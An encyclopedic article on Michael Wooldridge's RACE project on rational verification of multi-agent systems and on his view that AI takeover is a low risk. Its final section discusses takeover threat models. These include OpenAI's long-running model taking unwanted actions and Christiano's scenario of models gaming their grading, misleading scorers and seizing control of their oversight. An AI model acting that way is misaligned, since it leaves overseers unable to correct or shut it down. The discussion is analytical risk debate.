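# Michael Wooldridge: the RACE Project and His Public Views on AI Risk

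## The RACE grant and the question it asked

Michael Wooldridge is a British computer scientist at the University of Oxford, where he holds the Ashall chair in the foundations of artificial intelligence. He works on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, called agents, each pursue their own goal or their user's. He wrote the field's main textbook, according to *Professor Michael Wooldridge*, a profile by his Oxford college, Hertford. He was a professor at the University of Liverpool for twelve years before joining Oxford in 2012, and he headed Oxford's computer science department from 2014 to 2021. In 2025 he won the Faraday Prize, which the Royal Society describes in *Michael Faraday Prize and Lecture* as an award for communicating science to UK audiences. The Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, elected him a Fellow in 2026. In a statement in the University of Oxford's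 *12 Oxford Scientists Elected Fellows of the Royal Society* (2026), he called his election "recognition of the importance of the field of multi-agent systems" and said he was proud to have been a founder of the field. The public knows him for explaining AI and for doubting that machine takeover is among its main dangers.

From 2012 Wooldridge led RACE (Reasoning about Computational Economies), a project on how computer systems behave when their parts follow their own interests. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, paid for it with an Advanced Grant, an award for established researchers. The ERC had funded 294 of 2,284 proposals when it announced the results in *The ERC supports another 294 senior top researchers in Europe* (2012). Wooldridge was still at the University of Liverpool when he won, and his department there had already published the news in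 October 2011, in *Liverpool University Professor awarded £2million ERC Advanced Grant* (2011). The department said the work was needed because existing tools for analysing computer systems ignored economic factors, which are everywhere in e-commerce.

The grant was worth €2,129,617, according to CORDIS's *Reasoning About Computational Economies*, the project's entry in the EU's research database. All of it went to Oxford, where Wooldridge moved on 1 June 2012, the day the grant (number 291528) began. Liverpool remained listed as a beneficiary, with a share of zero. Before the move, Wooldridge (2012) advertised two five-year research posts in *JOBS*, a notice to a mailing list for researchers on agents, and described the aim as understanding "how computer programs behave in the presence of self-interested behaviour". The University of Oxford's *Reasoning about Computational Economies*, the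 project's home page, lists Paul Harrenstein, Tomasz Michalak and Giuseppe Perelli as team members. The grant also supported Julian Gutierrez, who co-wrote most of the papers discussed below.

The records disagree about when RACE ended. Oxford lists 31 May 2017, exactly five years after the start. A copy of the EU record at MLZ, a German neutron research centre, lists 31 May 2018 (*Reasoning About Computational Economies*, 2014, last updated by the centre in 2023). The original plan was almost certainly 2017. An older copy of the EU data, on Fabio Disconzi's *Reasoning About Computational Economies*, has the 2017 date. Oxford also advertised another RACE post in December 2014 for up to 28 months, which runs to May 2017 if counted from the closing date in January 2015. The EU contribution is the same in the older data and the current entry, so the project seems to have been extended by a year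 without new money, though none of these records gives a reason.

### What a system could do and what it will do

In computer science, verification means checking that a program behaves as its designer intended. Its most successful automated method, model checking, dates from the early 1980s and is now widely used in industry. An engineer builds a finite model of the system, a diagram of the states it can be in, with an arrow wherever one state can follow another. Any path along the arrows is a run, one possible history of the system. The engineer then states a property, and software tests whether it holds on some run or on all of them.

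An auction website might have four states: open, bid received, closed and crashed. To verify that the site never crashes, the checker searches for a path to the crashed state. If it finds one, it returns that path as a counterexample, and the programmer can see which sequence of events causes the fault.

Servers and networks have no natural stopping point, so runs in these models go on forever, and the properties need a language for talking about time. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for this purpose in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

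- G means "always". The formula G ¬crash holds on a run if the system is not in a crashed state at any moment of it.
- F means "eventually". F closed holds if the auction closes at some point, however late.
- GF means "always eventually", which amounts to "infinitely often". GF download holds if, at whatever moment one looks, another download is still to come. A run with a thousand downloads and then none satisfies F download but not GF download.

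All of this assumes one designer with one specification for the whole system. The RACE team's paper *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) argues that this assumption fails for multi-agent systems. Different agents work for different people, who may want incompatible things. RACE called such a system a computational economy, meaning a computer system whose parts have their own preferences and act strategically to satisfy them. One can still run an ordinary model checker on it, treating every choice open to an agent as another arrow in the diagram. This correctly describes what the system could do, but many of the possible runs require some agent to act against its own interest and will not occur if the agents choose well.

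The paper's example is eBay. Suppose programs bid there for their owners in auctions with a fixed closing time. A model checker would show that bids can arrive early, late or not at all, which is true but of little help to the auction's designer. In practice, many bidders wait until the last seconds, a habit known as sniping, because a late bid leaves rivals no time to respond. Sniping results from the closing rule and bidders' preferences, not from any requirement in the site's code, so a designer who leaves preferences out of the model cannot predict it.

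There is good evidence that the closing rule affects how late people bid. Amazon's auctions could end only after ten minutes had passed without a bid, so a last-second bid there gained nothing. Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, found significantly more late bidding on eBay than on Amazon. Experienced bidders bid late more often than novices on eBay but less often on Amazon, as one would expect if people were learning which strategy worked. Because the two sites also differed in other ways that field data cannot rule out as causes, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) ran controlled experiments. In *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, they found that the difference in ending rules was enough by itself to produce the difference in late bidding. These bidders were people, not programs, and RACE went on to assume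 something stronger than that bidders respond to incentives.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

That stronger assumption comes from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic interaction. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, an outcome for every combination of choices, and each player's preferences over the outcomes. In RACE, the players are the agents and the outcomes are the runs of the system. The simplest way to describe an agent's preferences is to give it an LTL formula as its goal. The agent then prefers every run on which the formula holds to every run on which it fails, and is otherwise indifferent.

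Wooldridge and colleagues illustrate this with two file-sharing programs. At each step a program either uploads or downloads, and a download succeeds only if the other program uploads in the same step. Each program's goal is to download successfully infinitely often, which is a GF formula in LTL.

A strategy is a rule that picks an agent's next move from the history so far. "Always download" is a strategy, and so is "upload first, then alternate". Once both programs have a strategy, the run is settled. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Some pairs of strategies in the file-sharing game show how the definition works:

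- Both programs upload first and then alternate. They move in step, so no download ever succeeds. This is not an equilibrium, because either program could start with a download instead and then succeed at every second step.
- Both always download. Again nothing succeeds, yet this is an equilibrium: a program that switches alone still faces a partner that never uploads.
- One starts by uploading, the other by downloading, and both alternate. Each reaches its goal, so neither has anything to gain from a change.

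The paper mistakenly states that in every equilibrium of this game, either both programs reach their goals or neither does. If one program always downloads and the other always uploads, only the downloader reaches its goal, but the uploader cannot improve its position by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Model checking tests whether any combination of strategies produces a run with a given property. The RACE team asked whether any Nash equilibrium produces such a run or, in a stricter version of the question, whether every Nash equilibrium does. They called the general approach rational verification and the check itself equilibrium checking.

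How much the answers to the two questions differ depends on the game. Suppose a program's only goal is to write to its own log infinitely often, and it can do so whatever the other programs do. A model checker will report a run on which the program stops writing, because such a run is possible. But no equilibrium produces that run, since the program would gain by resuming writing. In the file-sharing game, however, the restriction to equilibria removes no runs. Every run is produced by an equilibrium in which each program follows its part of the run but downloads forever after if its partner departs from it. A program that departs can then complete only finitely many downloads and misses its goal, so it gains nothing by departing. Ordinary model checking and equilibrium checking therefore give identical answers for that system, even though many individual pairs of strategies are not equilibria.

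Nash equilibrium may also not be the right standard of rational behaviour. A game may have several equilibria, as the file-sharing game does, and the definition does not determine which one the agents will reach. A game may also have none, in which case at least one agent would always rather have chosen differently. Game theorists have proposed stricter standards. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that Wooldridge co-wrote, acknowledges that some Nash equilibria would fail them and defends Nash equilibrium only as "a natural and appropriate starting point". So "what the system will do" means what it will do if the modeller has described the agents' goals correctly and the agents reach an equilibrium.

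### What the proposal promised and what the project delivered

Wooldridge's proposal centred on a model checking tool for computational economies, also to be named RACE. The project would "develop, apply, and evaluate" the tool and build the theory around it. The table lists the proposal's deliverables, as CORDIS records them, beside the results in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

| Promised in the proposal | Reported at the end |
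|---|---|
| A "robust and practical" model checking tool | A software tool, EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment), available online |
| New formalisms for describing computational economies | A new framework, equilibrium checking, with its basic mathematical theory |
| Theoretical results, such as complexity analyses and axiom systems | A classification of how hard the main decision problems are |
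| New algorithms and data structures | Core algorithms for equilibrium checking |
| A library of case studies in a variety of settings | No mention |

The summary closely matches the proposal on theory. It does not mention axiom systems, but the proposal gave them only as an example of the kind of result to expect. The tool exists under another name, and the summary contains no equivalent of the phrase "robust and practical".

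The library of case studies is the only deliverable that the summary doesn't mention. The team may still have done this work, since the summary is a single paragraph and ends with a broad reference to "a host of related research results". Individual examples do exist. The file-sharing game was a case study for EAGLE, a prototype tool that the team built before EVE, and Gutierrez and colleagues later published experiments comparing EVE with other tools. But the library was meant to demonstrate the tool across a range of settings. The final report describes the target as "a system like the Internet", whereas the 2016 case study had two programs and four variables. Wooldridge and colleagues remark that even there, checking the equilibria is a hard problem.

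## How rational verification works and how far it scales

Rational verification asks three yes-or-no questions about a game whose players have LTL goals. Gutierrez and colleagues define them as follows, with φ standing for the property that interests the designer:

- Non-Emptiness: does the game have at least one Nash equilibrium?
- E-Nash: does φ hold on the run that results from at least one Nash equilibrium?
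- A-Nash: does φ hold on the runs that result from all Nash equilibria?

Non-Emptiness is E-Nash with a φ that is always true. A-Nash can be reduced to E-Nash, since φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when its negation, ¬φ, holds in none. One algorithm can therefore answer all three questions. But if a game has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every property, including "the system crashes", so a designer should check Non-Emptiness before relying on that answer.

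### An example: the gossip protocol

Gossip protocols keep copies of the same data on several servers up to date. In the version that Gutierrez and colleagues model, each server is either serving clients or gossiping. A server that is serving may continue or switch to gossiping. If at least two servers gossip at the same time, they exchange updates and return to serving at the next step. A server that gossips alone has to wait for a partner. Each server's goal is to be in gossip mode infinitely often, written GF gossip.

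An ordinary model checker would find some bad runs here. All the servers might serve forever, so their copies diverge. Or server 1 might start gossiping and wait forever for a partner while its clients get no service.

Neither run can come from an equilibrium. A server can always reach its goal by switching to gossip whenever it is serving, whatever the others do, so every server gossips infinitely often in every equilibrium. This rules out the run on which all servers serve forever. It also rules out the run on which server 1 waits forever, because another server would eventually gossip too, and the exchange would send server 1 back to its clients. So the answer to A-Nash is yes for both "every server gossips infinitely often" and "every server serves infinitely often", although each property fails on some possible runs.

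Other properties hold in only some equilibria. With three servers, all three might gossip together again and again, or they might gossip only in pairs. Every server reaches its goal either way, so both patterns are equilibria. For the property "all three gossip at once infinitely often", the answer to E-Nash is therefore yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

Gutierrez and colleagues tested weaker properties on this protocol. They confirmed that no equilibrium has all the servers gossiping forever, and that in every equilibrium at least one server serves infinitely often. The protocol's rules guarantee both on every possible run, because whenever all the servers gossip at once, they all return to serving. An ordinary model checker would therefore have given the same answers. The tests were meant to measure speed, and they are not evidence that equilibrium checking finds things that model checking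 misses.

### The algorithm

A game can have infinitely many strategies, so an algorithm cannot try them all. EVE, the project's software tool, uses the fact that a player who reaches its goal has no reason to deviate, which means only the players who miss their goals need deterring.

The first step turns each LTL goal into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run one state at a time. Each state of the automaton has a number, and the run satisfies the goal if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The automaton for GF gossip needs only two states. It enters state 0 when the server gossips and state 1 when it does not. EVE runs these automata alongside the system. The result is a parity game, in which every goal has this even-number form, and it has the same Nash equilibria as the original game. No finite stretch of a run affects who wins a parity game, so whether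 the others can still stop a player depends only on the current state.

Next, EVE tries a possible set of winning players. With n players there are 2ⁿ such sets, and in the worst case EVE has to check them all.

For each loser under a given guess, EVE then finds the punishing states, from which all the other players, acting together, can keep the loser from its goal whatever it does. EVE keeps only the states that are punishing for every loser. It also deletes any combination of moves where a loser could reach a state that is not punishing for it by changing only its own move.

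Finally, EVE searches what remains for an infinite path that satisfies all the winners' goals. If it finds one, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows the path, and if a loser leaves it, the others punish that player from then on. The retaliation in the file-sharing game works the same way. For E-Nash, the path must also satisfy φ. If no guess produces a suitable path, the answer is no.

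In the gossip protocol, any guess that includes a losing server fails immediately, because the other servers cannot stop it from gossiping. A run in which all the servers switch back and forth together confirms the only remaining guess, that every server wins.

EVE's answers are also bisimulation-invariant, meaning they stay the same when a model is replaced with a bisimilar one. Two models are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other step by step, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas. Engineers routinely replace a model with a smaller bisimilar one before checking it, and this should not create or destroy equilibria.

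EVE achieves this by letting strategies depend on players' actions as well as the resulting states. From the states alone, the other players may be unable to tell who deviated and so whom to punish. Gutierrez and colleagues tested this on two bisimilar versions of a three-player game. EVE found an equilibrium in both. Two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, found one only in the first because their strategies depend only on states.

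### EVE's speed

PRALINE computes Nash equilibria but does not accept LTL goals directly. MCMAS, a general model checker for multi-agent systems, can express the existence of an equilibrium, but only for strategies without memory. Gutierrez and colleagues ran all three tools on a desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz Intel i5 processor and 8 GB of memory, and stopped any test that reached 7,200 seconds. The table gives the times, in seconds, for the gossip protocol.

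| Servers | EVE, Non-Emptiness | PRALINE, Non-Emptiness | MCMAS, Non-Emptiness | EVE, E-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 760.65 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 10.06 | timed out | 35.80 |
| 6 | 16.63 | 255.02 | timed out | 633.68 |
| 7 | 203.05 | 5,156.48 | timed out | timed out |
| 8 | 4,697.49 | timed out | timed out | timed out |

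MCMAS was the fastest with two or three servers, and EVE was clearly the fastest from four upwards. EVE's lead was larger on a voting protocol that controls access to shared data. With seven players, EVE took 33 seconds to check Non-Emptiness and PRALINE took 2,160. Non-Emptiness is the fairest comparison, because PRALINE and MCMAS do not support the other two questions, E-Nash and A-Nash. The team had to add two artificial players to each game to test these tools on those questions.

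EVE still reaches its limit quickly. Its running time for Non-Emptiness grew about fivefold from two servers to three and 23-fold from seven to eight, even though a protocol with eight servers has only 256 states. For E-Nash, which is closer to what a designer wants to know, EVE timed out at seven servers.

### Why the problem is hard and when it gets easier

Better programming will not remove this limit, because all three questions are 2EXPTIME-complete with LTL goals. In the worst case, the time any algorithm needs grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of size n.

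The length of the goals affects the running time most. An automaton for a goal of length m may need about 2 to the power of 2ᵐ states, which is 256 for m = 3, 65,536 for m = 4 and over four billion for m = 5. The running time grows exponentially with the number of players but only polynomially with the number of states in the system. In the gossip tests the goals are short, so the growth comes from the number of players. Each extra server doubles the number of states and the number of possible sets of winners, and triples the number of transitions.

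Another test by the team shows the effect of longer formulas. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles, and each wants to reach the other's corner. EVE checked whether some equilibrium avoids a collision. This took an average of 1.6 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid and 22.5 seconds on a 5 × 5 grid. Coordinates on the larger grid need one more binary digit, which lengthens the formula that rules out collisions.

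The cost falls sharply for simpler goals, as Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, proved. One simpler kind is GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF b₁ ∧ … ∧ GF bₙ).

In words, if all the a's keep happening, then all the b's keep happening. The gossip goal is a special case with no a's. The other kind of goal is mean payoff, where an agent receives points in each state and aims for the highest long-run average.

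| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

PSPACE problems need memory that grows only polynomially, though they may take exponential time. Ordinary model checking of LTL properties is PSPACE-complete, so restricting the check to equilibria does not put the problem in a harder class when the goals are GR(1) or mean-payoff. A proposed solution to an NP problem is quick to check, though it may be slow to find. The paper also shows how to decide whether some equilibrium gives the agents a total payoff above a chosen threshold, or gives the worst-off agent at least a certain amount.

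Gutierrez and colleagues call the high complexity of the general case "a key barrier to the wider take-up of rational verification". They prove theorems and leave practical tools for these easier cases to future work. Both this paper and the 2020 paper on EVE acknowledge RACE by its grant number, so research it supported was still being published in 2022.

### The assumptions behind an answer

EVE's answers also depend on the model being right. The method needs a finite model and a known goal for every agent. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, argue for starting from goals because the behaviour of a person or a complex robot can be hard or even impossible to model, while their goals are easier to identify. This is plausible for a bidder in an auction, but less so for an agent whose aims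 are unclear even to its developers.

EVE also assumes that every agent sees everything the others have done. This is a serious restriction, since bidders on eBay, the project's own example, cannot see each other's maximum bids. In games with more than two agents and imperfect information, whether an equilibrium exists is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every game. Some restricted classes of these games are decidable, and Gutierrez and colleagues planned to extend their algorithms to them. They also left out probability, partly because many probabilistic versions of the problem are undecidable too.

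Brice and colleagues raise a different objection to the assumption that agents play a Nash equilibrium, which is that an equilibrium may rest on a threat nobody would carry out. Suppose program A's goal is to use a shared database infinitely often, while program B's goal is only that the database never goes down. B's strategy is to shut the database down as soon as A uses it. A then gains nothing by using it, so staying away is a Nash equilibrium. But if A used the database anyway, B would defeat its own goal by carrying out the threat. EVE counts this equilibrium because, in its method, players who punish a deviation ignore their own goals. An equilibrium that is unlikely to occur can therefore make the answer to E-Nash yes or the answer to A-Nash no.

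A stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which someone has deviated. Brice and colleagues studied it in a slightly different setting, where one player's strategy is given and the problem is to decide whether that player reaches its goal under every rational response by the others. With parity goals, the problem is coNP-complete under either standard (in coNP, a proposed counterexample is quick to check). The stricter standard therefore adds little difficulty in theory, at least for goals already in parity form. When players want to reach a target as quickly as possible, the problem rises from coNP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

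Gutierrez and colleagues defend Nash equilibrium only as a starting point and say that a similar method could work for stricter standards. This seems reasonable for a first tool, but a designer should still look at the strategies behind an answer, which EVE can produce.

Nash equilibrium also considers deviations by only one player at a time. Wooldridge and his co-authors later relaxed this restriction in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023). The paper allows players to make binding agreements and studies the core, the set of strategy combinations from which no group of players can gain by deviating together. In the file-sharing game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both programs to download forever, but this is not in the core because both would gain by agreeing to take turns. The complexity of the main problems ranges from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME, one exponential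 above the Nash case. The paper assumes that something outside the system enforces the agreements.

### Recent work and agents built on language models

Much current research on equilibrium checking aims to relax these assumptions. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) notes that the field strongly favours deterministic systems, and extends the analysis to probabilistic systems that run for a limited number of steps. In *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice (2026) addresses the problem that a strategy can pass a test simply because no rational response to it exists, by testing the strategy against responses that are as rational as possible. The thesis also considers games with random strategies. If players in these games maximise their average payoff, no algorithm can always decide whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs in a given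 range. The question becomes decidable, though NP-complete, if every player is either extremely averse to risk or extremely drawn to it. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connects the subject to machine learning.

There seems to be no published application of rational verification to agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Wooldridge has written about such agents, however, as the last of eight authors on *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025), a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The paper argues that many LLM systems described as multi-agent lack basic features of multi-agent systems. Developers train the models individually, not to cooperate or compete, and a central program often directs their interaction. Wooldridge's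 funding for the paper came from an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the acknowledgements do not mention RACE.

La Malfa and colleagues call for more use of formal methods, but the problems they describe would also make rational verification difficult. LLMs can give different outputs for the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, whereas EVE assumes deterministic strategies. In one early system, two LLMs sometimes swapped their assigned roles, so a goal specified for one of them might not describe what it did. La Malfa and colleagues also want agents to act independently, without waiting for one another, while EVE's players all move at the same time. They suggest combining LLMs with formal methods by using an LLM to extract the details of a task from a messy description and a formal planner to produce a plan that is guaranteed to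 reach the goal.

It is also doubtful that LLMs play Nash equilibria. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which LLMs departed systematically from Nash equilibrium in classic games, though newer models may play closer to it. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, Zhu (2025) proposes defining an equilibrium for these agents as a combination of prompts, where each player chooses a prompt to guide its model's reasoning. The resulting actions can differ from those in a classical Nash equilibrium, so a tool that assumed the classical kind might check the wrong runs.

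Not everyone agrees that LLM agents should follow the older theory more closely. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) treats training for social behaviour as one design choice among several. It proposes studying the interaction between what models learned in training and their social situation.

Wooldridge himself sounded more enthusiastic in the abstract of *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026), his keynote at the main conference on multi-agent systems. He wrote that LLMs had "given new life to our old dream" of teams of expert programs. His example was co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system that divides a complex problem among several agents. But those agents work together on one task, whereas equilibrium checking is most useful when agents serve people with conflicting interests, as in negotiation.

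*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) deals with that case. Its authors knew of no earlier work that applied the formal verification of multi-agent systems to check whether LLM agents follow a negotiation protocol. Their own software uses the simpler method of checking individual messages against fixed rules while the agents negotiate. These checks are fast enough for a live system, but they cannot prove in advance that the agents will never break a rule.

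## Wooldridge's argument that AI takeover is not a leading risk

Wooldridge studies software agents that pursue their goals strategically, at each other's expense if necessary. He nevertheless thinks AI systems are very unlikely to gain control over people against their will. He has argued this mainly in popular books, lectures and interviews over several years, so the argument is informal and scattered.

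### Where he has made the case

Wooldridge has written two popular introductions to AI, a short Ladybird Expert book in 2018 and *The Road to Conscious Machines* in 2020 (Royal Society, *This is not the AI we were promised*, 2026). The second was published in the US in January 2021 as *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (OverDrive, 2021). It contains a section called "The Singularity is Bullshit". Krzanowski's review in a philosophy journal, *The road to conscious machines* (2021), reports that Wooldridge concludes there that machines have no chance of soon outgrowing human intelligence in the way the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts, and perhaps never will. The book treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, as possible but not close. Penguin's description of the book, *The Road to Conscious Machines*, lists "dystopian robot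 takeovers" among the "unlikely prospects" that dominate public debate.

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Dunn (2021), in *The Road to Conscious Machines is an accessible and highly readable history*, recommended it to readers of the *New Statesman*. A short blog review, *Michael Wooldridge* (2021), welcomed it as an "antidote" to Kurzweil and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is known for warning about superintelligence. Curtis (2020), in *Can a machine think?*, was more critical. She doubted that someone so embedded in AI research could really scrutinise the moral questions it raises, though she did not dispute his view of takeover. The only published replies that name Wooldridge seem to be reviews like these. The strongest objections come from researchers who argue the opposite case without mentioning him.

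Wooldridge reached his largest audience in December 2023, when the BBC broadcast his Royal Institution Christmas Lectures. The series is for 11- to 17-year-olds and draws about three million views a year, according to the University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*. The Royal Institution said the third lecture covered fears about AI, "some justified, others not". He stated his position on extinction most directly that month, in an interview for Evans's *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (2023). He discussed the psychology of the fear in a longer interview, Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge* (2025), which probably took place in 2024 because he says the excitement over ChatGPT was "last year".

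In 2026 he spoke more about the limits of current models than about takeover. In his Royal Society lecture on 18 February, he argued that these models fail basic tests of rational intelligence. On 10 March, *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), from the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, reported his prediction that the commercial rush to release AI products would cause a major disaster. Neither the lecture's abstract nor RNZ's summary mentions takeover. His next popular book is about game theory, and Hachette's *Life Lessons from Game Theory* (2026) dates it to May.

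Wooldridge therefore seems not to have changed his conclusion about takeover between 2020 and 2025, and he did not withdraw it in his 2026 statements. He did, however, revise his view of what the technology can do. According to Curtis, he wrote in 2020 that machines could neither understand a story well enough to answer questions about it nor interpret what was happening in a picture. Chatbots now do both routinely. In December 2023 he told Evans that language models had made possible things that were "just philosophical debate until three years ago".

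Wooldridge has said less about the separate question of whether larger models will keep improving. The chapter list for his conversation with Bi, *The First 80 years of AI, and What Comes Next*, includes "Why Foundation Models Won't Lead to AGI". (Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.) An undated summary of one of his articles, on Big Think's *Michael Wooldridge*, describes language models as impressive but far from human-level. Both claims are about where the approach will end up, and they leave room for a good deal of improvement on the way.

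### What he denies and what he leaves open

Wooldridge has not set out his argument as a numbered list, but it has four premises:

1. Anyone who knows how a language model works can see that it will not escape and take over.
2. Nobody has given him a plausible account of how AI could threaten human existence.
3. A runaway "singularity", in which machines improve themselves beyond human control, is not credible.
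4. Improbable catastrophes have a strong hold on people, so the fear spreads further than the evidence for it.

These premises support ranking takeover low, but they do not show that it is impossible, and Wooldridge has not said that it is. In the conversation with Bi, he called the runaway story "deeply implausible" but gave no probability. A person could find takeover implausible, rank it below several other dangers and still give it a one in a hundred chance.

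He has also left several related possibilities open. The 2020 book does not rule out AGI or even conscious machines. In another section, "Be careful what you wish for", he warns that complex AI systems may take actions nobody expected. His example is the paperclip factory, a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. In summarising part of his third Christmas Lecture, the Royal Institution asks whether AI in charge of weapons could accidentally start wars and endanger human survival, which would be an existential risk without any takeover. In *Looking under the hood of AI*, a Lab News interview from around the time of the lectures, he said he did not know how realistic it was that AI might come to manipulate people, but thought the possibility deserved consideration.

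A House of Lords committee that Wooldridge advised took a similarly qualified position. He became specialist adviser to its inquiry into large language models in 2023, and its chair, Baroness Stowell, thanked him in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). In its report, the committee gave existential risk a "non-zero likelihood" but did not expect it to materialise within three years, a period that ends in early 2027. Lord Strasburger objected in the same debate that this was little comfort to anyone hoping to live longer than that. The committee's finding does not establish what Wooldridge himself thinks.

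### Does the mechanism rule out takeover?

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Wooldridge told Evans that people need not worry about ChatGPT "crawling out of the computer and taking over", and that looking at how it works makes this clear. He said there is no mind on the other side of the screen, only a statistical algorithm. He compared AI to a calculator or a laptop when speaking to Lab News.

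This argument was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, which did nothing until a user typed a message and then produced text. But it leaves out the software around the model. Developers now build agents, in which a program passes the model's output to other software as commands, feeds the results back as new text and repeats this, sometimes for a long time. A model that predicts the next word can then edit files, run code and send messages.

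OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company had given to some staff. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult open-ended problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not caught and paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of the model's whole course of action.

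The model's lack of a mind doesn't settle much either. The players in EVE are also mindless, each a small program with a formula for a goal, yet the tool can still compute how they would obstruct one another. Takeover depends on which actions a system selects, and knowing that it predicts words is a poor guide to what it will do. Wooldridge conceded something close to this in the same interview with Evans, when he said that researchers don't understand exactly why the models go wrong or what they are capable of.

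The failures that OpenAI saw in its long-running model are evidence that understanding how a model works is not enough to rule out trouble. OpenAI understood its model in far more detail than a lecture audience could, but its tests before deployment still missed these failures.

But they are not evidence of an attempted takeover. A model can take an action nobody wanted without aiming to control people, and OpenAI was still able to pause access once it noticed. A takeover would require a model that people could no longer stop.

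Wooldridge's February lecture partly answers the worry about agents. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports his argument that current models are often inconsistent, struggle to revise their beliefs coherently, and lack awareness of time and the state of the world. The last point applies less to an agent that can read a clock and inspect files. Inconsistency is a better argument, because taking control from people would presumably require carrying out a long plan with few mistakes. However, developers are working hard to make models more consistent, so this protection may not last.

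### Is there a plausible route to extinction?

Wooldridge's second premise, as he told Evans, is that he has yet to hear "a plausible scenario" in which AI becomes an existential risk. He had already included one scenario, the paperclip factory, in his book, so the premise depends on what he counts as plausible.

In February 2026, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described companies racing to build systems that could eventually overpower their creators, with human civilisation as "collateral damage" (quoted in Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). He believes that the chief executives of the main companies would each like to stop, but that none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake their company and investors would remove them.

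This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. It explains why companies might go on building systems they consider dangerous, but not why those systems would turn against anyone.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models from human feedback, has an answer to that. In *My views on "doom"* (2023) he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. His worry is that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and that models may learn to game the grading. Combined with Russell's race, this gives a sequence of steps:

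- Competition pushes companies to train ever more capable models and to give them more work with less checking.
- Training favours whatever earns a high score, including misleading the people or programs that do the scoring.
- A sufficiently capable model finds that it can secure its aims more reliably by controlling its own oversight than by doing what people want.
- By the time people notice, they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

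There is evidence for the first two steps. The third and fourth are predictions, and most of the disagreement is about them. Wooldridge accepts much of the first step, since he also blames commercial pressure for the disaster he expects. But he expects an accident that destroys public trust and leaves people still able to react.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a way of arguing about such a sequence one step at a time. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to assign their own probabilities to four statements and combines them as

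risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

A is a precondition for the rest. B and C are two ways things could then go wrong, such as an AI system acquiring a goal of self-preservation or developing its own subgoals. D means that existing defences would still protect us. If B and C are independent given A, the part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of them happens.

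If a reader gives A an even chance, B and C 10% each, and D 90%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.1, or about 1%. Someone whose views are closer to Wooldridge's might put B and C at 1% each, which lowers the risk to about 0.1%. Neither set of numbers is based on measurement, and the result depends heavily on the guesses for B and C. Still, a person can doubt every step and arrive at a risk that few would accept from a power station. Bengio has become more insistent. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to staff at the leading developers.

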